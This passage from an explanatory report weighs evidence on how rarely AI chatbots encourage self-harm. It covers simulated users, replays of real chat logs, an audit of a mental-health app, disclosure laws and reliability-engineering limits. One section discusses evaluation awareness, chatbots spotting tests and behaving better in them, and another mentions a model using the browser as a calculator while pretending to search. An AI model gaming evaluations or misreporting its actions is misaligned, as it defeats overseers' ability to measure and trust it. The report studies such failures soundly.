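Another reviewer objected that SIM-VAIL stops at ten turns and does not reproduce an app's memory of past chats. Most simulated tests have the same limits. Longer conversations are technically easy to simulate, but a model playing a user over thousands of messages could drift out of character, so the tester would also have to check for that.

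### How realistic the conversations are

The reviewers' harshest criticism was that the study relied entirely on simulations and model grades. In response, Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 clinicians online to rate individual exchanges without knowing the chatbot, the profile or the judge's score. Of 488 ratings, 44 percent were "reads as genuine", 36 percent were "broadly plausible" and 1 percent were "clearly artificial". The reviewer who made the criticism called this addition "powerful", but asked for more detail about the clinicians and how the researchers managed their work.

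The ratings are good evidence that single messages sound believable. They are weaker evidence about whole conversations, because a series of believable messages can still form an unlikely story. They also don't show how common such users are, since a convincing persona could represent one user in ten or one in a million. And clinicians know how patients talk to them, which may differ from how people type to a chatbot.

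The clinicians' ratings of concerning behavior correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. This supports using the model in place of one clinician, but the model and a clinician could still often disagree about particular exchanges.

The results can also depend on which models play the user and the judge. When GPT-5 replaced Anthropic's models in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating rose from 1.02 to 1.9. This was still lower than any other chatbot's rating in the original test, so the researchers rule out favoritism as the reason for its good result. But they did not retest the other eight chatbots with GPT-5, so they are comparing ratings from two different tests. A company that wants to support a claim of a very low failure rate should use simulated users and judges from several developers, and report each result.

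MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a more complete check of another simulated test. Experts rate the scenarios, the conversations and the judge's verdicts, which makes errors easier to locate. For example, if the scenarios are realistic but the conversations are not, the problem is probably the model that plays the user.

A common worry is that simulated people disclose suicidal thoughts too readily. A language model told to play a suicidal person may state them in its first message, in clear and complete sentences, whereas a real person may spend an hour on other subjects first. Chatbots handle open statements better than hints, so such a test would make them look safer than they are.

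Suppose a chatbot never fails when users are open about their intentions, but fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations when they only hint at them. If 80 percent of simulated users are open, the measured failure rate will be about 1 in 5,000. If only 40 percent of real users are open, the real rate is about 1 in 1,700, three times as high. Stratified sampling can correct for this, but only if the tester knows what share of real users are open.

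DistressBench labels each conversation as openly or indirectly distressed, and its guidelines asked for imperfect grammar, emotional swings and everyday wording. Transluce's use of real chat patterns is another way to make simulations more realistic. Both approaches are sensible, but neither alone shows that simulated users open up as slowly as real ones. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, argues that testing this would require comparing the simulations with a huge set of real chat logs, which most researchers don't have. Moore, who led the study of delusional spirals, looked for such logs after an earlier study. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, Moore had become convinced that simulations weren't enough.

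### When a chatbot recognizes the test

The Center for Humane Technology warns that leading models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from normal use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and can adapt their behavior to perform better on tests. A chatbot might therefore be more careful with simulated users than with real ones.

The effect on the upper bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a chatbot recognizes a share *a* of the test conversations and never fails in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Only the unrecognized conversations provide evidence, so after *n* clean conversations the bound is

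3/((1 − *a*) × *n*).

With 650 clean conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 217 if the chatbot recognizes none of them as simulated, 1 in 108 if it recognizes half, and 1 in 22 if it recognizes 90 percent. If it recognizes them all, the test gives no bound. The calculation is valid only if the unrecognized conversations are typical, and they may be milder than average. The most extreme personas, which testers include to provoke rare failures, may be the easiest to recognize.

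Detecting that a user is simulated could also make a chatbot look less safe than it is. If it treats the user as fictional, it might write a dark story that it would refuse to write for a real person in danger. Testers therefore can't assume that detection always makes a chatbot look safer.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognized that it was in an automated audit. If their judge would have noticed every written sign of recognition, zero cases in 810 conversations gives an upper bound of about 1 in 270 on the rate of such signs. But a chatbot could recognize a test without mentioning it. The nine chatbots also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at spotting tests.

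The Center for Humane Technology suggests more sophisticated tests that are harder for models to game. To measure progress toward such tests, a developer could mix simulated conversations with real ones and use a separate model to tell them apart. If that model is right 95 percent of the time, the chatbot under test may be able to tell them apart too. If it is right only half the time, no better than guessing, the simulations are at least realistic enough that this model can't distinguish them from real conversations.

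## What can be learned from real conversations?

A chatbot's logs contain messages from real users, so testers who work from the logs don't have to guess how people in crisis write. The developer holds nearly all of these logs. It can use them before a release to see how a new model would have replied to past users, or after the release to review the model's actual replies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

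Before releasing a model, OpenAI can use a method called Deployment Simulation to forecast how often it will misbehave (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Researchers pick a user message at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge grades a sample of real replies to check the forecast.

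The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may be more likely than others to choose a temporary chat, so the sample could miss some of the most relevant conversations.

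The forecasts were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. When the rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half between two models, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, was right in 7.

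The method did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, and it covered all 20 categories. They also improved the method and filed new forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

One of the 20 categories is self-harm, defined as "unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide". The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies to messages of any kind.

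| New model | Previous model's measured rate | Forecast for the new model | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

For all three models, the previous model's rate was closer to the truth than the forecast was. With so few cases, chance could explain some of the errors. If the GPT-5.4 forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it rested on about 11 flagged ones, and chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between 5.5 and 3.7 per 100,000. With the same number of replies, the GPT-5.2 forecast would have rested on about two flagged ones when the measured rate implies ten, which is hard to explain by chance. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real app, and have since fixed what they think was the main difference.

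The measured rates are a rare example of a company publishing how often its chatbot's replies go wrong on self-harm in real use. They look alarming next to the limit of 1 failure in 100,000 relevant messages, or 1 in 200 million messages of any kind if 0.05 percent of messages are relevant. GPT-5.4's rate was 1 in 27,000 of all messages. If every flagged reply answered a relevant message, the judge flagged 7.4 percent of the replies to relevant messages.

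That figure is not a rate of encouragement, because the category covers unsafe assistance, which may mostly be information, and some of the flagged replies may have gone to people who showed no sign of distress. False alarms could also account for the whole figure. A judge with a specificity of 99.996 percent would flag about 4 in every 100,000 acceptable replies, even if the chatbot never failed. The researchers had validated their judges for earlier work but don't report a specificity for this category.

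### The smallest rate a replay can measure

OpenAI does not expect the method, at its current scale, to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. About 1 message in 2,000 is relevant, so that threshold equals 1 in 100 relevant messages, a thousand times the limit. The largest sample, about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, would include about 350 replies to relevant messages. If none of them encouraged self-harm, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 117.

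Finding an unlisted kind of misbehavior takes more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. To have a 99.5 percent chance of appearing that often, a behavior must have an expected count of about 20, or a rate of 1 in 35,000 across 700,000 replies. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but a new way of encouraging self-harm could be far rarer than 1 in 35,000 and still exceed the limit.

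A company could do much better by replaying only relevant messages. If it replayed 300,000 of them from different users and found no failures, it could support the claim that the failure rate for the next reply is below 1 in 100,000, provided that its detector did not systematically miss indirect hints and its judge did not miss failures. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that future work sample risky conversations more often and then correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

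Replaying real conversations also seems to solve most of the problem of evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of traditional tests. This gap overstates the advantage of replay over a good simulated user, because the traditional tests were mostly math, coding and artificial scenarios about deception, and the model's reasoning mentioned obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

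OpenAI ran a stricter check on its employees' coding sessions, using a language model to imitate the tools that the coding model called. OpenAI gave a checking model the real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With the most realistic imitation, it picked the wrong one 49.5 percent of the time. Nobody has published the same check for conversations about suicide.

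### When the user can't react to the new reply

A replay ends after one reply from the new model. The user never sees that reply, so the test can't show whether it would have led them to open up, argue, leave or become more desperate. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, so if the new model tends to steer conversations in a worse direction, a replay will miss most of that effect.

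Suppose a new model fails on 1 in 100 replies once a conversation has drifted into shared hopelessness, and never fails otherwise. With the old model, 1 in 10,000 relevant messages comes from a conversation that has drifted, but with the new model it would be 1 in 1,000. Replaying the old conversations with the new model would predict a failure rate of 1 in a million, but the real rate after release would be 1 in 100,000. A replay can also overestimate the failure rate if the new model is better at preventing this drift, because the old conversations still contain the old model's mistakes.

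Williams and colleagues have some evidence that, on average, it matters little which model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and the rates for the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. In early experiments, simulating several replies instead of one didn't noticeably improve the forecasts either. But these results cover successive models from one company and traffic of all kinds. Long conversations with people in crisis make up a tiny part of that traffic, and the effects of a change in the chatbot's manner would have the most time to build up in them.

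A replay is still a good way to learn how the new model would reply to a particular person at a particular point in a conversation. To study what happens after that reply, a tester could have a language model play the user from there on. The opening would be realistic, but the result would again depend on how well a language model imitates a person in crisis.

### A version for outsiders

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Researchers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their chats released. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the rates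 in real ChatGPT use across 19 categories, including self-harm.

The old public conversations predicted current rates better than one might expect. 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the related tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to roughly check whether a company's published rates are plausible, or to compare companies that will never share their logs.

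It is much less useful for measuring a rare failure with people in crisis. In a sample of 100,000 replies, the lowest failure rate above zero that can be observed is 1 in 100,000, and that counts replies to messages of any kind. If 0.05 percent of the messages were relevant, there would be only about 50, and finding no failures in 50 replies would put an upper bound of about 1 in 17 on the failure rate. There may be even fewer relevant messages, because people who know that strangers will read their chats are less likely to write about suicide, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge for sensitive subjects in general. The conversations are also short, and about two thirds have no more than two user messages.

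### Auditing an app in use

An audit looks at replies that users actually received. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, an app that Slingshot AI designed for mental health support. Half were from September 2025 and half from December. All came from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should refer users at risk to a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. For the audit, a judge model read every conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier missed.

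| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed and no crisis resource given | 3 | 0 |

All three misses involved self-injury rather than suicide, and the researchers call them edge cases. In one, an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message was the only sign. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't name a crisis line. In the third, it helped the user calm down, again without naming one.

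Three misses in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015 percent. With the multiplier for three failures, 7.8, the upper bound is about 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,600 conversations. Most conversations contained no risk, so the rate among the 800 that the judge flagged is more informative. That rate is 0.38 percent, with an upper bound of about 1 percent. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and excluding those raises the upper bound to about 1.4 percent.

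These bounds allow only for chance. No person read the other 19,200 conversations, so the count leaves out any risk that both the judge and the psychologists' procedure missed. If 1 in 1,000 of those conversations contained a missed risk, there would be about 19 more misses, six times as many as the audit found. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their rate a lower bound. The December result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because under the stricter rule the psychologists received only a quarter as many conversations as in September.

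More important than any of this, the audit counted missing crisis resources rather than encouragement. If Ash had encouraged a user to self-harm while the banner was on the screen, the conversation would have counted as a success. Nobody checked what the chatbot wrote in the 456 conversations that the classifier detected. If the psychologists had read all 800 flagged conversations for encouragement and found none, the upper bound on the rate of encouragement would have been 1 in 267 flagged conversations. That would have been a valuable result and taken little more than twice as much work.

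The audit also provides little evidence about general chatbots, because its users had chosen a mental health app, agreed to the research, and talked to a model trained for this purpose. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI. A company with a stake in the results therefore chose the event, set the rules for review, and described the three misses as edge cases, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. The two psychologists agreed on 97 percent of the conversations they read, so at least the final judgments didn't depend much on who made them.

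### Why the tests looked worse than real use

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash and three GPT-5 models on four published test sets. The first had 30 questions about suicide, which Ash answered directly 11 percent of the time and the GPT-5 models 54 to 68 percent. Some of these questions ask for national statistics, so a direct answer isn't necessarily a failure, and Ash's reluctance to answer even those may be a fault. The second set included ten requests about self-harm and suicide. Ash gave harmful replies to these 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 44 percent for the GPT-5 models. After a follow-up message meant to weaken its safeguards, Ash's rate rose to 10 percent. On the other two sets, which used openly dangerous requests and longer attempts to get around safeguards, every model responded safely at least 98.9 percent of the time.

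The researchers conclude that failure rates were far higher in tests than in real use. This is plausible, since test writers choose difficult requests, but the comparison can't establish it. The tests counted direct or harmful answers to dangerous questions, while the audit counted missing crisis resources in conversations of every kind. Counting only flagged conversations in the audit is enough to remove much of the gap. Crisis resources were missing from 0.38 percent of them, almost the same as Ash's 0.4 percent failure rate on the ten requests. The tests also used the chatbot without its classifier, while the audit included both.

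The real conversations included a case that few test writers would have thought of. One user set up a private code of symbols and colors for self-harm and how close they felt to it. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted the symbols using their earlier meanings and gave crisis resources. A judge shown only a single message from the conversation could not have understood it.

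### Monitoring after a release

OpenAI also monitors real use of ChatGPT, from which it estimated in October 2025 that undesired replies about self-harm had fallen by 65 percent. Unlike a replay, such monitoring includes users' reactions, the app's memory and everything else that affects a real conversation.

OpenAI did not publish the rate before or after the change, so undesired replies could have fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,900. It also introduced other safeguards at the same time as the new model, so the model may not have caused the whole drop.

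A trend like this also depends on how the company measures it. If OpenAI's detector started to pick up milder conversations, where chatbots do better, the failure rate would fall even if the replies didn't improve. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones as its definitions and methods change. Real rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the app's hidden instructions may explain part of that. A low failure rate in one week is therefore weak evidence for a claim about a whole year.

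### Complaints and deaths

Families and users sometimes report failures that the company's own monitoring missed. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025. According to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, his parents say a chatbot guided him to that decision. A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a particular reply, but not how often it gives such replies.

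Incident reports alone can't establish a chatbot's failure rate, because they don't show how many relevant messages it answered and they capture an unknown share of its failures. Suppose a company receives 20 confirmed reports in a year in which its chatbot answers 520 million relevant messages. If people report every failure, the rate is 1 in 26 million, far below the limit. If they report 1 in 1,000 failures, there were 20,000 failures and the rate is 1 in 26,000, almost four times the limit.

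A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a chatbot almost never encourages self-harm, because people probably report only a small share of failures. A user who wanted agreement may not see the reply as a failure, a user who has died can't report it, and relatives may never see the conversation. The share reported is also unlikely to stay constant. News coverage or a lawsuit can prompt people to report old cases, so the number of reports may rise while the failure rate falls.

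Deaths are even harder to interpret, because investigators have to work out what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. People who tell a chatbot that they want to die are already at higher risk of suicide. Comparing those who received a bad reply with those who didn't can't show whether the replies contributed to any deaths, since bad replies may be more common in the longest and most desperate conversations. Deliberately giving bad replies to some of these people as an experiment would be indefensible.

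Even a large increase in individual risk could be undetectable in total deaths. Suppose 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1 in 10,000 of them would die that week whatever the chatbot wrote. That is 150 deaths, and the number would vary by about 12 from week to week by chance. If the chatbot encourages self-harm 100 times a week, and each time raises that person's risk to 1 in 100, it causes about one extra death a week, too few to detect against that variation. A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot is getting safer should therefore count the replies that encourage self-harm, which graders can identify from the text, rather than wait for evidence of the harm they cause.

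### What the law makes companies report

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to report some figures, but not yet those needed to calculate a failure rate. SB 243, a California law from 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires companies to report each year, starting on July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

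The law limits the reports to these items, so they won't include the number of bad replies or relevant conversations. A company with 100,000 referrals may have had 110,000 users at risk or a million. If referrals double the next year, the company may have more users in crisis, a better detector, or a detector that raises more false alarms. An earlier version of the bill would have come closer to providing the missing numbers. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July 2025, that version would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot prompted them, and to have regular outside audits.

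Oregon and Washington have copied the count of referrals, but they require companies to publish it online instead of sending it to a state agency, according to the law firm Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Oregon's deadline is December 31 each year, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The procedures that companies publish don't fill the gap either. Anthropic's procedures explain how it detects users at risk and shows them a banner with crisis services, but not how often the detection fails or how often Claude replies badly.

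California's newer law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, could produce better evidence about children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, companies must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, undergo independent audits, and set up a way to report incidents, which the state's attorney general will oversee.

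Whether California's audits produce a failure rate depends largely on rules that the attorney general has yet to write. The June version of the bill, analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), set a deadline of January 1, 2028 for those rules. Audit reports would be confidential, though qualified researchers could apply for anonymized totals. The risk assessment would have to use data from actual use to cover how likely the chatbot is to cause harm, which is hard to isolate. An audit that only confirms that a company has a crisis procedure will not provide a failure rate. California will have one if the rules also make auditors grade a random sample of replies to children's relevant messages and publish the number of replies graded and the number of failures.

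## Why can testing alone not prove extreme reliability?

The rarer a failure has to be, the longer it takes to show that it is that rare. Engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots existed, when aircraft, railways and nuclear plants came to depend on software. For critical systems on civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this figure as reasonable. Even at that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

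### A million years of testing

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated in 1993 how long a test of such a system would take. Their example has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If testers run *n* copies at once, replace any that fail, and stop after *r* failures, the test takes on average 10¹⁰ × *r*/*n* hours. Waiting for a single failure takes about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. For a system that fails once in a billion hours, these times are a tenth as long, but one copy would still need about 114,000 years. A test that aims for no failures is no quicker, since by the rule of three, one copy would have to run for about 342,000 years without failing to support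 that rate.

These times assume that testing runs no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input a month but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second. Testing it to the same reliability takes only 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. They also point out that testers have to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

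A chatbot is much more like the slow system. A person in crisis might send 20 messages an hour, while the company can run thousands of copies of the chatbot at once. At ten seconds per reply, 1,000 copies could produce 300,000 replies in 50 minutes. The limit of 1 failure in 100,000 replies is also less strict than the aviation requirement. It allows one failure in 5,000 hours of conversation at 20 replies an hour, which Butler and Finelli would call "moderate reliability". So their result doesn't rule out testing the claim that a chatbot almost never encourages self-harm.

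A stricter claim would be that a chatbot receiving 520 million relevant messages a year would fail less than once a year on average. To show this, a company would need about 1.6 billion replies without a failure, each to a different relevant message. That is three years of the chatbot's entire relevant traffic.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures implies about the future. Suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate of *λ* per hour, so its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is *e*^(−*λt*). To represent ignorance, they treat every value of *λ* as equally plausible before the test. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule makes the high rates less plausible and gives *λ* the probability density *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of *e*^(−*λt*) over that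 distribution:

∫ *e*^(−*λt*) × *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), with *λ* running from 0 to infinity.

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Someone who starts with no knowledge of the system's reliability and wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

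The same argument works for chatbot replies. With a uniform prior on the failure rate *p*, *n* clean replies give *p* the density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the next *m* replies are all clean is then

∫ (1 − *p*)ᵐ × (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), with *p* running from 0 to 1.

For *m* = *n*, this is just over one half. So 300,000 clean replies, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, give only about an even chance that the next 300,000 will be clean. A chatbot that gets 10 million relevant messages a week would send that many replies in about five hours. Its chance of getting through the week without a failure would be about 3 percent, and raising that to 95 percent would take 190 million clean test replies.

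The even chance of another clean run of the same length depends on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that theirs is unrealistic. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is about 71 percent. A more confident prior raises it further, but the conclusion then comes mostly from the prior. In one of their examples, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must have put that chance at about 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

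### Where the limit falls among safety standards

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, the standard limits the chance that the function fails when needed, called the chance of failure on demand. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The table also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a function meets the upper limit of each on-demand band.

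| | Failure on demand | Clean trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
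| Limit for the chatbot | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 5,000, at 20 replies an hour |

If each relevant message counts as a demand, the chatbot's limit is at the strict end of the strictest band. It is also ten times stricter than 1 in 10,000, which, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is the lowest failure probability the British nuclear industry's guidelines let engineers assume for safety-critical software.

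But the on-demand bands are for functions needed no more than about once a year. At 1 failure in 100,000 demands, such a function would fail about once in 100,000 years, while a chatbot with 10 million relevant messages a week would fail 100 times a week. Measured per hour of one person's conversation, the chatbot's failure rate would be 20 times the limit for even SIL 1. So a company could cite the same standard to make the same chatbot look excellent or unacceptable. Each level also has requirements for how engineers develop a system, so a company can't earn one through testing alone.

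Engineers disagree about how useful such numbers are for software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method gave enough confidence. It instead directed developers to follow good practice and document it.

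### What driving records have shown

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. Human drivers in the US had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

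Testing for more common outcomes takes much less driving. The fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more driving than showing that the cars match them. If the cars really caused 20 percent fewer deaths, a fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they caused fewer.

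Google's project has since become Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58. The multiplier for three failures is 7.8, so the upper bound on Waymo's rate of these more serious crashes is about 13 percent of the human rate, if the human figure is exact. This is strong evidence, and it needed far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion because the outcome is more common than death and the improvement is much larger than 20 percent.

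An independent study of about 50 million miles also found an improvement. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 (reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's published comparison combines them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even if Waymo's cars had caused none, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock require. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo's record because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

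A clean record in one city can prove very little. Waymo reported that its cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 percent chance of also having none. By June the cars had driven 8.6 million miles, still with no serious crashes, and that chance had fallen to about 15 percent.

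### A record holds only for the same kind of use

In reliability engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in use and how often it meets each one. A failure rate measured under one profile can be wrong under another, even if nobody changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of computer operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They wrote that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment was for software.

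The human benchmark that Waymo compares its cars against leaves out freeways, and Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on a highway and that, in a separate incident, one had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. The ban doesn't contradict the cars' good record on surface streets, but that record couldn't show how they would handle freeway construction.

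Waymo had previously issued recalls over faults in other unusual conditions, including flooded roads and stopped school buses, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's results, one engineer noted that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this was true only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers.

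A chatbot's operational profile is the mix of conversations that real users have with it. If a company adds a voice mode or launches the chatbot in a new country, the company needs new evidence for those uses, though the old test result still holds for the old ones.

### Why steady improvement is not enough

As engineers fix failures, reliability-growth models use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable a program has become and predict how it will improve. If those times keep getting longer, the program is becoming more reliable, and the model extends that trend. Littlewood and Strigini consider such predictions accurate in many cases, but only for modest reliability targets.

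Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on. When a command and control system was tested, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults appear early, so engineers fix them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. In data on some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

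Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to an earlier experiment in which engineers had removed faults from a program one by one. On average, each fault appeared about a quarter as often as the one before. To meet the aviation requirement, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

A growth model looks more useful at the chatbot's limit of 1 failure in 100,000. On the same trend, removing eight faults would bring the failure rate below that limit, and the eighth would take about 65,000 inputs to find. That is far fewer inputs than a test with 300,000 clean replies uses, but it is enough only if the trend continues beyond the data and every fix works.

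Fixes don't always work. California had already restricted Waymo's freeway service after similar incidents in May, and the company made changes, but the regulator found that its cars kept entering construction zones. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. This is a particular problem for chatbots because retraining a model to correct one kind of reply can change its replies to every other kind of message. After such a fix, the company needs a new test without failures, so the growth model doesn't reduce the amount of testing required.

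### How well the comparison holds

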